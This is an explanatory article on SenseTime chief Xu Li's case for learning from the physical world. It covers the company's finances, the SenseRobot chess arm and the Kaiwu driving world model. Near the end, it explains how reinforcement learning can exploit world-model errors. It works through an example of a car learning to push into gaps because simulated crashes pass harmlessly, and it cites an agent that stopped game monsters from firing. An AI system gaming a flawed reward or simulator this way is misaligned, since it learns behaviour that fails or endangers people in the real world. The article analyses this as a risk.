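# Xu Li on embodied AI, robotics and world models at SenseTime

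## Xu Li, SenseTime and the argument for learning from the physical world

Xu Li is a co-founder, the chairman and the chief executive of SenseTime, a Chinese artificial intelligence company. SenseTime began in 2014 with software that interprets images, and it now earns most of its money from generative AI. In 2025 Xu argued that AI had nearly used up its two main sources of knowledge, the images people have labelled and the text people have written. He said the next source would be the physical world, which machines will have to explore for themselves. SenseTime and the companies that grew out of it have worked on three kinds of machine relevant to this claim: a chess-playing home robot, self-driving cars and general-purpose robots.

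### From computer vision to generative AI

SenseTime became known for computer vision, the branch of AI that works on images and video. It sold face recognition, software that improves phone photographs, and systems that analyse a city's camera footage. Xu said in a speech on New Year's Eve 2025 that the company's services covered more than 200 cities and that its algorithms had reached more than four billion devices. SenseTime listed in Hong Kong in December 2021. The United States restricted exports to the company in 2019 and American investment in it in 2021, citing its alleged role in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, which SenseTime denies.

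SenseTime turned to generative AI in April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It launched SenseNova, a family of large models that included a chatbot. Cao and Ren, in the South China Morning Post, presented SenseNova as the company's answer to ChatGPT. Xu told them that such systems would spread among businesses in China before they spread among consumers.

SenseTime then reorganised on 3 December 2024. Xu announced the change in an internal memo, which Tian described in *SenseTime restructures to focus on AI cloud and vision models*. Under the name "1+X", SenseTime kept one core business, made up of computing infrastructure, the large models that run on it, and their applications. The X stood for the businesses it spun off into separate companies, each with its own chief executive, including cars (SenseAuto), home robots (SenseRobot), healthcare and retail. Xu wanted to reach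 profit sooner and steady the cash flow. He had already pointed out that computing power had replaced researchers' salaries as the main cost of AI.

Xu moved the businesses that build machines for the physical world out of SenseTime's core less than eight months before he told an audience in Shanghai that intelligence would next come from that world. The move is compatible with his argument, since the spun-off companies still use SenseTime's models and computing, and they can raise outside money for work that may take years to become profitable. But SenseTime's revenue shows where its business lies. The figures below come from its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

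| Segment | First half of 2025, RMB million | First half of 2026, RMB million | Share of 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 1,815.5 | 2,327.2 | 79.9% |
| Computer vision | 436.0 | 496.8 | 17.1% |
| X businesses | 106.7 | 86.9 | 3.0% |
| Total | 2,358.2 | 2,910.9 | 100% |

The X line fell because SenseTime deconsolidated some of these companies, meaning it stopped counting their sales as its own. The 3.0% therefore excludes some of the spun-off companies' sales.

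In the same half-year, SenseTime made its first profit since its listing, RMB617.3 million, after a loss of RMB1,489.3 million a year earlier. Higher sales and lower research spending narrowed the loss, and gains on investments turned it into a profit. SenseTime booked RMB2,127.5 million of "other gains". The largest part, RMB1,248.7 million, was an unrealised rise in the value of its investments, after deducting the share belonging to outside partners in its funds. Another RMB521.0 million came from disposing of subsidiaries. Without the other gains, the operating profit of RMB945.2 million would have been a loss of about RMB1.18 billion. SenseTime's adjusted net loss, which excludes changes in the value of investments and share-based pay but includes the gains on disposals, was RMB385.9 million, two-thirds smaller than a year before. Some of the holdings that rose in value were companies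 that SenseTime had incubated under 1+X, so the physical-world businesses now affect its accounts partly through investors' valuations of them.

### Four terms

Embodied AI, or physical AI, senses and acts through a machine in the physical world, such as a robot or a car. The machine has to choose actions before it can see their results, and a world model helps by predicting how an action will change a scene. The model estimates p(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. For a robot arm, s might be a camera image of a cup on a table, a might be a push of two centimetres to the left, and s′ the image after the cup has slid or tipped over.

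If the system uses each prediction as the next starting state, it can try out a long series of actions without moving the arm, but its mistakes carry forward too. An Bo, one of several academics who spoke to the Chinese newspaper 环球时报 (Global Times), said today's world models lack stable performance on long, open-ended tasks. Their short clips look convincing, but over longer predictions the errors build up until objects vanish or break the laws of physics.

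An older way to give robots practice is to write a simulator by hand. Its weakness is the sim-to-real gap, the drop in performance when a system trained in simulation moves to the real world. For example, a robot that learned to walk on a simulated floor may fall on a real one that is slightly more slippery.

The fourth term, "native multimodal model", means a model trained from the start on text, images and other data together. The cheaper method is to add vision to a finished language model. Lin Dahua, a co-founder of SenseTime and its chief scientist, compared the two methods in an essay. According to SenseTime's summary, models with vision added later often fail to capture how words and pictures relate, while joint training lets a model integrate the two more deeply. With SenseNova 6.0, SenseTime merged its separate language and vision models into one series.

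### Labels, then text

Xu gave the fullest version of his argument in July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. In *A Decade of AI Evolution*, Xu (2025) began by asking where intelligence comes from. He said that better algorithms and faster chips matter, but that the material machines learn from defines a period of AI.

In the first period, which he dates from about 2011, that material was labelled images. The internet held plenty of pictures, but people had to label each one, and a model learned only what the labels contained. The resulting models were narrow, and SenseTime's platform for cities held more than 10,000 of them for different tasks in different fields. The second period began around 2017 and 2018 with the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Text needs no labels, because the knowledge is already in the sentences,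 and Xu holds that it carries far more knowledge for its size than images or video. He credits this density for language models' ability to handle tasks that nobody trained them for.

Xu said one person would need about 10 years to label the 14 million images in ImageNet, the collection on which Geoffrey Hinton's team made its breakthrough in 2012. He said one person would need about 100,000 years to write the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which he put at 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). He called this a thousandfold increase, but by his own figures it is ten-thousandfold.

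Both of his starting figures are also off. In 2012 Hinton's team trained on the competition subset of ImageNet, about 1.2 million images, rather than the whole dataset. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported in the GPT-3 paper that they trained on 300 billion tokens, drawn from a collection of roughly 500 billion. At Xu's own working speeds (about seven and a half seconds an image, eight hours a day, and some 20,000 tokens of writing a day), the labelling time falls to ten months and the writing time to 40,000 years, which makes the ratio closer to 47,000.

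The corrections therefore strengthen Xu's argument. But a person's working time is an odd measure of knowledge, and a rough count of information is better. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries at most log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, so 1.2 million labels carry at most about 12 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes. Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries about one bit per letter, and a token is about four letters long, so GPT-3's training text carries more than a trillion bits, about 100,000 times as much as the labels. Bits are not knowledge either, but the step from labels to text was enormous by any of these measures, and Xu is right to treat it as a change in kind.

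### When the text runs out

Xu then predicted that natural-language data would run out by 2027 or 2028, because people write new material far more slowly than computing power grows. His dates fall within the much wider range given by the best-known research on the question. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that, if trends continued, developers would be training on the whole stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. They put that stock at around 300 trillion tokens, a thousand times what GPT-3 used.

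Running out in this sense means that a training set can no longer grow by adding more human writing. The argument moves too fast here, because models need not stop improving when developers have other material. SenseTime was using some of it before Xu spoke. In its announcement of SenseNova 5.0, *率先完成“云、端、边”全栈布局* (2024), the company reported a training set with a large amount of synthetic data, which software generates. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and a score for each attempt steers its training. A computer can often score attempts in mathematics and programming, so the supply of practice does not depend on how much people write.

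SenseTime's plans for 2026 rely on this kind of learning. In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, the company describes speeding up its reinforcement learning, and it intends to feed the results of office tasks and users' reactions back into its models. A model trained this way learns what works through interaction, as Xu wants, but it interacts with software. His case for robots and cars needs a further premise, that models can learn things from the physical world that they cannot learn from software. This is very plausible for handling objects and moving among people, but much less obvious for intelligence in general, and Xu does not argue for it separately in the 2025 speech.

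### More from the pictures already there

Before turning to robots, Xu proposed an intermediate step of extracting the untapped knowledge in the internet's images and video. SenseTime's approach is to train native multimodal models on text and images together, with long chains of reasoning that refer to both. Xu reported that the model that did well at audio conversation and at reasoning over images also became markedly better at reasoning in text alone. He concluded that knowledge from multimodal data can pass into a text model and help it reason about space and physical behaviour.

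This would be an important result, but Xu gave no scores for it. Establishing it would require training two models of the same size on the same text, one with images and one without, and comparing them on text-only tests. The gain may also have a more ordinary explanation. Chains of reasoning about pictures consist largely of written steps, and practice at writing out steps could improve a model's reasoning in text whether or not it learned anything from the pictures. Xu himself attributed the gain to the richness of the reasoning chains.

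SenseTime's later results do not distinguish between the two explanations. The company reports that SenseNova U1.5-Lite, a small model that interprets and generates images, scored 68.3 on VBVR-Pro, a test of visual reasoning, against 56.4 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. This gives some support to joint training for visual tasks, but it does not show how much a model can learn from pictures and then use in words.

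### The kittens and the physical world

Xu added that data from books and the internet will eventually run out, and that people do not start by learning from either. Infants learn by acting on things and seeing what happens, well before they have language. If interaction produces intelligence in people, he argued, then data from interaction should produce it in machines.

His evidence was a 1963 experiment with kittens. As Xu told it, a rod joined two cats. One could move freely and "learned much faster" than the other, which could not move and only watched the same scene. The paper on the experiment, by Richard Held and Alan Hein, supports a more limited claim. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark, then put them in a kind of carousel with striped walls for three hours a day. As one kitten walked, a system of bars carried the other through the same turns in a small gondola, so that both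 saw much the same stripes. The carried kitten could move its head and paws but could not walk.

Held and Hein then tested three visually guided behaviours: stretching out the paws when lowered towards a table edge, avoiding the deep side of a glass-covered drop, and blinking at an approaching object. After an average of about thirty hours in the apparatus, the kittens that had walked passed the tests, while their passive partners failed. The passive kittens could still follow a moving object with their eyes, and after two days of running free in a lit room they too reached for surfaces and avoided the drop. Until then, they had lacked the link between what they saw and how their own bodies moved. The experiment did not test reasoning or learning in general.

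This is still the right experiment to cite for a robot that has to place its hand on a cup. A machine that has only watched video may well lack the same link. The experiment is weak support for the broader idea that active exploration is essential to intelligence, and language models, which learned a great deal without a body, are an awkward counterexample.

Wang Xiaogang, a third co-founder, had made the point about exhausted data a few weeks before Xu did. He told Zhang (2025) in *Cars Will Fuel AI's Leap to Robots Once Internet Data 'Drained Dry'* that cars would take over from the internet by continuously supplying data from the physical world. Su Hao of Fudan University, who spoke at the 2026 conference, called language a shadow of the world. He argued that people learned by handling things and only afterwards put the experience into words, so a model that has seen only the words will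 invent facts until the physical world can correct it. China's Securities Times (证券时报) reported his remarks in *物理智能的使命，是把人还给人*.

Robots explore real rooms slowly, and there is far too much to explore, while simulators bring the sim-to-real gap. Xu proposed generating the experience with a world model instead, and he used the speech to launch one, Kaiwu, which SenseTime built first for driving. He acknowledged that such models fail and showed generated clips in which one car passed through another and a white car drove over a black one.

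Better video would not settle whether a world model, which learns from recordings, can produce anything the recordings lacked. It can at least produce new combinations. A model trained on separate recordings of rain, night and a lorry changing lanes can combine them, so a driving system can train on a scene that no camera caught. But if the model has the physics of a wet road wrong, the driving system will learn the mistake, which will show up only on a real road. Xu left the matter open, saying that whether a small base of data can yield more data was a question "well worth pursuing".

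### What Xu has said about AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose term for AI that can do most of what human minds can do. Xu uses it less often and less precisely than SenseTime does. At the SenseNova launch in April 2023, he used it to name a period. SenseTime (2023) quoted him as saying that in the era of AGI, models and data would grow very fast, as would the demand for computing, for which SenseTime had already built the infrastructure. Wang Xiaogang, not Xu, forecast in the same release that AGI would lead to a symbiosis of humans and machines. That November, at a forum SenseTime held with HKSTP, the operator of Hong Kong's science park, Xu said he hoped to keep innovating with local partners as AGI developed (HKSTP, 2023).

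At the launch of SenseNova 5.0 in April 2024, Xu talked about the scaling law, the pattern of models improving as their size, data and computing power grow. He also talked about building up a model's knowledge, reasoning and execution in layers. The line in SenseTime's announcement about advancing steadfastly towards general AI is the company's wording.

Xu did not use the term AGI in his 2025 keynote. He spoke instead of a third wave, after perception and generation, in which AI interacts with the physical world. He gave the same sequence at another Hong Kong forum in December 2025, and the remarks that SenseTime (2025) published do not mention AGI either. In July 2026, 证券时报 reported him as saying that AI was moving without limit towards AGI and then ASI, or artificial superintelligence, and that using it well depended on setting reasonable boundaries. But his main speech at that year's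 conference focused on office assistants and video tools that let ordinary people do specialists' work, according to *商汤科技徐立：AI真正走向大众不是替代人 而是放大每个人的能力* (2026), a news report on 东方财富网 (Eastmoney).

The strong claims about AGI and the senses come from Lin Dahua and the company. Lin called combining several kinds of data the necessary path to AGI in gmt8press' *Interview with Lin Dahua, co-founder of SenseTime* (2025), at the time of the 2025 conference. The reason he gives in his essay is that intelligence is fundamentally autonomous interaction with the outside world, and language only describes that world. A year later, SenseTime adopted "Physical AGI" as a long-term goal in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, meaning AI that understands three-dimensional space and physical laws, predicts changes and interacts continuously with its surroundings. In the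 statements above, Xu does not define AGI, say when it will arrive or say that it needs a body. His own claim is that once the text is used up, the next large supply of training data will have to come from machines that act in the world.

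## The SenseRobot chess robot

When Xu made that argument in Shanghai, SenseTime had for nearly three years been selling a machine that acts in the physical world. SenseRobot is a small robot arm that sits beside a board and plays against a person by moving real pieces. It costs about as much as a phone.

### From Chinese chess to four games

SenseTime launched the first SenseRobot model on 9 August 2022. It played xiangqi (Chinese chess) and cost RMB1,999, or RMB2,499 for the Pro version. It was the company's first consumer product, and South China Morning Post's *China's AI champion SenseTime hits consumer market for first time* noted that SenseTime had lost RMB17 billion the year before. Xu said at the launch that the goal was to "create a robot that can physically 'think' and 'act'" (SenseTime, 2022). He wanted it to keep children company as they grew up and to help older people understand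 new technology.

SenseTime gave the robot an arm, although a tablet can play xiangqi just as well. Shen Hui, the dean of SenseTime's Innovative Engineering Institute, said the team kept the arm through nine design revisions because they hoped the robot would interact with children like a real friend. SenseTime also pitched the robot to parents as a way for children to play without staring at a screen.

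The Go version followed on 14 June 2023, priced at RMB3,799 for early orders and RMB4,999 for a set with a case and a power bank. Shen told China Daily that it was much harder to build than the xiangqi model (Wang, 2023, *SenseTime unveils Go robot powered by AI*). He highlighted the arm, which has to pick up small pieces precisely. Xu credited progress in computing power, very accurate hand-eye coordination and good engineering. He said he hoped to "redefine the future of household robots" (Cao, *AI firm SenseTime unveils consumer robot that plays Chinese game of Go*).

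SenseTime showed a version for international chess at a robot conference in August 2024 and promoted it with a match in September. *SenseTime’s AI Robot "Yuanluobo" Defeats Two Chess Champions* (Sun, 2024) reports that it cost RMB4,999, or RMB4,799 if bought in advance, and added a language model for conversation. A later four-in-one model combined several games. Xu took it to state television on 31 December 2025, where the chairman of the carmaker GAC received it in a gift exchange. According to SenseTime, Xu said he hoped it would give families more relaxed and interesting company. His speech that evening was about education and did not mention the robot.

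SenseTime has since added more versions of the robot. A June promotional article, 中金在线's *618福利叠加国家补贴，元萝卜一站式暑期成长单品选购指南出炉* (2026), lists the four-in-one as a beginner's model, alongside an edition made with the retailer JD.com that adds draughts and another themed on the film *Zootopia* that teaches programming. The single-game models are still on sale. A SenseTime employee said in BRICS Africa Channel's *SenseTime Envisions an AI-Empowered Future* that the company also sells the robots in Japan, South Korea and parts of Europe.

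It is much harder to say how many people have bought one. SenseTime gave Cao no sales figures in 2023 but claimed that the xiangqi robot was the top seller among similar products in that year's June shopping festival. Another promotional piece, 中金在线's *销量领跑京东“618”！元萝卜凭实体交互实力深耕AI陪伴新赛道* (2026), put the brand first among "AI companion robots" on JD.com at the start of that year's festival, and third among all robots, behind AgiBot and Unitree. It gave no sales figures either.

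In its interim results, SenseTime (2025) counted home robots among the X businesses, which together brought in RMB106.7 million in the first half of 2025. If all of that revenue had come from robots at RMB1,999 each, SenseTime would have sold about 53,000, so actual sales in those six months were probably far lower.

It is also unclear whether SenseRobot has found outside investors. In its 2025 results, SenseTime named its chip and driving units as the ones that had raised money and become independent. The *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* adds ACE Robotics and the healthcare company SenseCare to the list of businesses with new funding, but neither list includes SenseRobot.

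### How the robot makes a move

The international chess model has a camera on a rod above the board. The board connects to the robot's base by cable and clips onto it, so the camera, arm and squares stay in the same positions relative to each other.

1. The player moves a piece and presses a button on the board. In another mode there is no button, and the robot treats the move as finished once the player's hand has left the board.
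2. The software finds the pieces in the camera image and works out what has changed since the last position. If the move breaks the rules, the arm puts the piece back.
3. A game engine, the program that does the actual chess thinking, examines possible continuations and picks a reply at the chosen level of difficulty.
4. The software converts the starting and target squares into positions for the arm. The arm opens its claw over the piece, closes it, lifts the piece and sets it down. For a capture, the other piece has to come off the board first.

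The robot uses stored calibration numbers to match each point in the camera's picture to a point the arm can reach. SenseRobot tells owners on its support page to restart the game if the board has moved since they switched the robot on. Otherwise the arm may put pieces down off-centre or miss them when it tries to pick them up. If the calibration numbers are missing, the robot has to go back to the factory.

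Xiangqi pieces and Go stones are easier for a robot to recognise and handle than chess pieces because they are flat and about the same height within a set. The arm can always descend to the same level, and an overhead camera sees each piece almost exactly where it stands. Chess pieces vary in height and shape. SenseRobot (2024) called recognising and handling them the main challenge in developing the chess model, and addressed it by giving the arm a three-fingered claw and new control software.

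The camera's part of the problem is simple geometry. Suppose a single camera hangs at height H above the board, and a piece of height h stands at a horizontal distance d from the point directly below the camera. If the software treats everything in the picture as lying flat on the board, the top of the piece will seem to stand too far out by

d × h / (H − h).

If, for example, the camera is 40 centimetres above the board and the piece is 15 centimetres out, a disc one centimetre thick would appear to shift by about 4 millimetres. A king 8 centimetres tall would appear to shift by 3.75 centimetres, which is nearly a whole square on a small board. The software therefore has to either find the base of the piece or identify the piece and correct for its height.

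The robot's claw must open around a piece without hitting its neighbours. SenseRobot warns that it may knock other pieces if they stand too close together, especially the flat-topped rooks and queens, and advises owners to move crowded pieces apart by hand. The arm may also grab at nothing if the player and robot put down pieces at the same time, and a piece held briefly near the edge of the board may register as a move.

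Setting up the board before a game is probably the robot's most demanding task. During play, the software can track each piece from the known starting position, but during set-up it has to recognise pieces wherever the last game left them. SenseRobot says this takes three to five minutes, or about six to nine seconds a piece if all 32 need moving. In online games on the chess site Lichess, the player's clock keeps running while the arm makes the opponent's move, and SenseRobot suggests finishing the game on a phone or computer if time gets short.

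### The public matches

SenseTime has promoted the robot mainly by having it beat strong players. On 15 October 2022, it held a xiangqi event with the Shanghai Chess Academy, which 850,000 people watched online. The robot played one game against each of two opponents. Gu Bowen, a youth champion, chose level 16 of the robot's 26 and lost. Xie Jing, a grandmaster and former world champion, chose level 26 and also lost, SenseTime (2022) reported. *AI-powered Chinese chess robot triumphs over grandmasters* (China Daily, 2022) uses the plural "grandmasters" in its title, although Gu was not yet a grandmaster.

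In Beijing on 25 September 2024, the chess version beat Zhou Yichen, a 15-year-old national youth champion, and then played a single game against Hou Yifan, a four-time women's world champion. Hou, playing White, took three pawns with her queen while her king was still in the centre. *Impossible Match* (2024), an annotated record of the game, marks the third capture, on move 20, as the disastrous one. Hou resigned, laughing, after the robot's 32nd move. In the same year, the Go version beat the French player Benjamin Dréan-Guénaïzia in a three-stone handicap game at the European Go Congress, according to SenseRobot.

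None of these results should surprise anyone. The chess robot's numbered levels run from an Elo rating of 200 to 2,900, with a separate mode at 3,200. Elo ratings predict results. A player rated D points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points a game, counting a draw as half. Notebookcheck gives Hou's rating as 2,633. If the company's ratings are on the same scale as hers, the robot should score about 82% against her at 2,900 and 96% at 3,200.

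Software that strong was not new. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a chess program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires, scoring 9.5 out of 10. The robot's engine would also have beaten Hou if a person had moved the pieces for it, as a person did for Deep Blue.

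The matches did test the arm a little. Against Hou the robot made 32 moves, nine of them captures, so if it cleared the captured pieces itself, it had to pick up and put down 41 pieces. Even if it made no mistakes, 41 successes in a row would rule out only a failure rate above about 7%, or one grasp in 14, at 95% confidence. A robot that failed that often would frustrate a household. Judging the arm's reliability would require its failure rate over thousands of games in ordinary homes, with poor light and impatient children, not just a win over a grandmaster.

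Comparing the robot with ordinary xiangqi software, Xie said he was most impressed by its agility and steady operation. He seems to have recognized that these were what was new about it.

### Does it learn from the physical world?

Xu later argued for machines that gain knowledge by acting and seeing what happens. The chess robot acts, but there is little sign that it learns this way. SenseTime credited "deep learning and self-training" for the first model's skill at xiangqi, but in board games self-training normally means that a program plays against itself on a computer, which is much faster than playing with a robotic arm.

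It can do this because the rules of chess amount to a perfect world model. For any position s and legal move a, the next position s′ is certain, so p(s′ | s, a) is always 0 or 1 and the robot doesn't have to learn it from experience. A robot that handles cups or laundry has no such rules. Chess is therefore one of the worst games for testing whether physical experience makes a machine more intelligent, though it is a sensible choice for a product that has to work.

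The physical side of the task does involve uncertainty, since a piece may stand off-centre, slip in the claw or topple over. The chess robot relies on calibration to link sight with movement, whereas Held and Hein's kittens had to walk about to form that link. If the calibration is wrong, the robot has to be restarted or sent back to the factory. A machine that learned from its own movements could in principle correct the error by nudging a few pieces and watching where they went.

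The robots could learn from use in the home through data that owners choose to send to SenseRobot. The company says this data helps it improve the product and diagnose faults such as false reports of an obstruction. Engineers could also use it to train better recognition or grasping and send the result to every robot in an update. That would be learning from physical interaction across many machines, though the company describes the scheme only as a way to improve the user experience. The data would still cover only the same few games on the same board, which limits what any model could learn from it.

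A newer feature opens the SenseRobot arm to OpenClaw, an open-source project for AI agents that carry out tasks for users. According to 中金在线, developers can use the camera and arm to recognise, pick up and place tabletop objects other than game pieces, following instructions in ordinary language. The article gives no success rates. If the feature works well, it makes the arm a cheap tool for experiments. But it only adds new instructions for an arm that can already grasp and place objects, and there is no sign that the arm improves with practice.

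The better case for SenseRobot is about manufacturing. Ma Kun, a SenseTime co-founder who runs the robot business, told Sun that nobody since Deep Blue had mass-produced a chess robot for the home, and SenseRobot calls itself the world's first company to mass-produce intelligent robotic arms for domestic use. That claim depends partly on the word "intelligent", because Novag, a Hong Kong maker of chess computers, sold one with a mechanical arm in the early 1980s. But an arm that finds pieces by camera, places them to within millimetres and initially sold for RMB1,999 is a real engineering achievement, whether or not it is evidence of intelligence. The low price also matters to Xu's argument, because nobody will collect experience from millions of homes with arms that cost as much as a car.

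Three weeks before SenseTime launched SenseRobot, a different chess-playing robot at a tournament in Moscow gripped a seven-year-old boy's finger and broke it. The head of the city's chess federation said the boy had moved before the machine was ready. That robot used an industrial arm, far stronger than it needed to be to move chess pieces. SenseRobot, a product for children, has a much smaller arm. Its software checks the board for obstructions such as a hand, and by default the player must wait for a blue light before moving. These sensible precautions depend on a setting in which the robot knows where everything should be and the person waits for a turn.

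## Driving and the Kaiwu world model

Driving suits Xu's idea of learning through action much better than chess does, because people on the road don't take turns and they react to whatever the machine does. SenseTime set up SenseAuto, its vehicle business, in 2021 and put Wang Xiaogang in charge. Wang has made most of the technical claims about its driving systems, while Xu explained the Kaiwu world model to a wide audience in July 2025.

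### UniAD

Older driving software is a chain of separately built modules. One finds objects in camera images, another predicts where they will go, and a third plans a path, usually with thousands of hand-written rules. Each module passes on its mistakes and throws away details that a later one might need. End-to-end driving replaces the chain with one trained system that turns sensor data into a planned path. Wang said in KrASIA's *SenseAuto’s end-to-end AI model push* that SenseTime began working on this in 2017, when Honda asked it for a car that could drive with cameras alone and no high-precision map.

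SenseAuto's best-known system, UniAD, comes from *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, which won a best paper award in 2023 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Yihan Hu, Jiazhi Yang, Li Chen and 13 colleagues wrote the paper, many of them at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and some at SenseTime. Neither Xu nor Wang was an author. UniAD still has separate parts for tracking, mapping and prediction, but its developers train them together, using errors in the final path to correct the earlier parts as well.

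The paper reported a planning error 51% lower and a collision rate 56% lower than those of an earlier camera-based system. Both were measured on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The test compares the planned path with what the human driver did next, and the other cars in the recording cannot respond to the plan.

SenseAuto demonstrated UniAD in vehicles at the Beijing motor show in April 2024. According to KrASIA, the cars reportedly handled city and country roads using only cameras and an ordinary navigation map. Wang admitted that the system needed hand-written rules as a fallback, because the worst behaviour of an end-to-end model is hard to predict, but he expected to remove rules as the model improved. He said that SenseAuto had to get the system into cars in 2025 and had "no plan B".

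### Practising inside a world model

Imitation learning trains a system to copy recorded drivers. In its simplest form, if a driver in situation s chose the action a\*, training adjusts the driving system π to make that choice more likely, by minimising

−log π(a\* | s)

over all the recordings. The method needs a great deal of good driving, and Wang told Zhang that perhaps only 1% of what human drivers record is useful. It also teaches little about recovering from mistakes, because careful drivers seldom make the mistakes in the first place.

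SenseAuto announced its answer, R-UniAD, at a developer conference in early 2025. As Wang explained in 42HOW's *商汤新自动驾驶技术能超越人类吗* (2025), a large model first learns by imitation on computers in the cloud, then practises by reinforcement learning inside a world model. Finally, SenseAuto distils it, training a smaller model to reproduce the large one's behaviour on a car's chip. Wang acknowledged that this last step always loses some ability.

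During practice, the driving system receives a generated scene s and chooses an action a, such as braking gently. The world model generates the next scene s′ from its estimate of p(s′ | s, a), and a reward function scores the result. The cycle repeats from s′. Training changes the driving system to raise its expected total score, so it can find manoeuvres that no recorded driver tried.

For this to work, the model must take the car's action as an input. *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Wang and Yang, 2025) defines a driving world model more broadly, as a function that uses past camera images and laser scans to predict the next scene and the car's next position. Such a model can forecast what a typical driver will do, but to train a better driver, it must also predict what happens after an unusual choice.

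Wang claimed that R-UniAD could cut the need for data by a factor of ten. He gave the example of a traffic situation so difficult that only 10% of good human recordings show a driver getting through it. Imitation learning can use only those recordings, but reinforcement learning needs just an image or a short clip as a starting point for repeated attempts, so the other 90% become useful too. This is a sensible argument about how many recordings a developer can use, but it does not measure how well the resulting system drives. When reporters pressed him for the actual reduction, Wang said it needed more practical validation.

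SenseAuto presented Kaiwu, the world model in this scheme, at its AI Day in Shanghai on 27 November 2024, the earliest public presentation with a firm date. Zhang also dates the launch to that month. But Gasgoo's *SenseAuto unveils advancements in smart cockpit, intelligent driving tech* (2024) described Kaiwu that day as "upgraded", so an earlier version probably existed inside the company. Kaiwu does not seem to have been on show at WAIC in July, where SenseAuto's exhibits included UniAD and a decision-making model called DriveAGI, according to 42HOW's *WAIC 2024* (2024).

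At that point, Kaiwu could generate up to 150 seconds of video from eleven camera positions. SenseAuto released version 2.0 at the Shanghai motor show in April 2025. Taibo Network's *Shangtang Jueying's Generative AI Automotive New Product Debuts at Shanghai Auto Show* (2025) described its interaction as near real-time. Speed matters because a driving system chooses a new action several times a second and has to wait for the next scene before each choice.

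### A car cuts in

Xu's main example in July 2025 was the cut-in, in which a car pushes into a gap in the next lane. Xu said that beginners hesitate and that experienced drivers have to take risks. An automated system can hold up traffic if it is too cautious or hit somebody if it is too aggressive. He also described two automated cars that both try to cut in, block each other and keep trying to outdo each other.

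Learning this on the road would take a great deal of driving, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that another vehicle cuts in front of a car every 100 kilometres, and that one in 5,000 of these cut-ins becomes a near miss. There would be one near miss every 500,000 kilometres, so collecting 1,000 would take 500 million kilometres of driving. A fleet of 100 test cars, each covering 300 kilometres a day, would need about 46 years. If only 2% of the driving happens at night in the rain, collecting 1,000 near misses in those conditions would take 50 times as long. It would be irresponsible to provoke near misses in traffic to collect them faster.

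With a world model, developers can generate many variations of a few recorded cut-ins. Xu said Kaiwu could vary the light, weather, road shape, traffic density and speed, and vehicle size, as well as the timing and angle of the manoeuvre. But developers cannot learn from the model how often each variation occurs in real traffic. If they train on too many dangerous cut-ins, the car may brake for every driver who drifts towards the line.

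Customers' cars could also supply the data. On the same invented figures, a million of them driving 30 kilometres a day would cover 500 million kilometres in 17 days. This supports Wang's view that cars are the best source of new data once the internet's text is exhausted. He told Zhang that tens of millions of vehicles would give AI a base for moving on to robots. Carmakers would still have to agree to share the recordings, and someone would have to find the useful 1%.

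Wang wants cars to supply data from the physical world, but he also wants to rely on them less. He told 42HOW that simulation supplied about 20% of SenseAuto's data and that he hoped to raise this to between 50% and 80%. The best way to reconcile these aims is to have the world model generate many variations of the difficult situations that cars find. Most of the trial and error would then take place in generated video, with the physical world used for starting points and, eventually, testing.

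### What Xu showed, and what can go wrong

At WAIC, Xu showed Kaiwu turning a written description into seven matching videos, one for each camera on a car. For example, a lorry that leaves the side camera's view must appear in the front camera's view at the right moment and with the same number plate. The system that SenseAuto had put into production that spring also had seven cameras.

He then showed a simulator that responds to steering, braking and throttle, and compared it to the racing game *Need for Speed*. This was the more important demonstration. When a person turns the wheel, they supply the action a, and the seven views change to show the next scene s′. A driving system can take the person's place and practise in the simulator. Xu also opened a Kaiwu platform where anyone could generate clips from a written prompt, though this is easier than responding correctly to every movement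 of the wheel.

Xu openly criticized generated video for cars that passed through or over each other, long waits, and results as unpredictable as drawing a card. He said that if a model simulated physics poorly, turning the wheel could make roadside trees jump. He presented Kaiwu as the remedy but did not say how often it still made such mistakes.

The rate matters because reinforcement learning can exploit them. Take another invented example, in which a car can either wait, for a score of 0.3, or force its way into a gap. A successful merge scores 1 and a crash −5. If the real chance of a crash is 20%, forcing the gap is worth

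0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2

on average, so the car should wait. Now suppose that in half of the crashes the world model lets the two cars slide through each other, and the reward function counts a successful merge. The apparent chance of a crash falls to 10%, forcing the gap seems to be worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the system learns to push in. More practice in the same model will only make the habit stronger.

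David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber observed this kind of failure in 2018. They trained a program to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of a video game, and it found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing. In the least random version of the model, the program survived an average of 2,086 time steps. In the real game it lasted 193, slightly worse than a program that moved at random. Making the model less predictable reduced this behavior and raised survival in the real game to 1,092 steps. Developers can also use separate geometric software to check for overlapping cars. That would catch one car driving through another, but not a car that brakes unrealistically well on a wet road.

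### What independent tests have found

Another weakness of world models for driving is that they simulate dangerous actions poorly when trained only on careful human driving, as Yang, Chitta and colleagues found in *ReSim*, a 2025 paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. If the command is to steer off the road, such a model may show the car staying safely on it. This error is especially harmful for reinforcement learning, which has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad.

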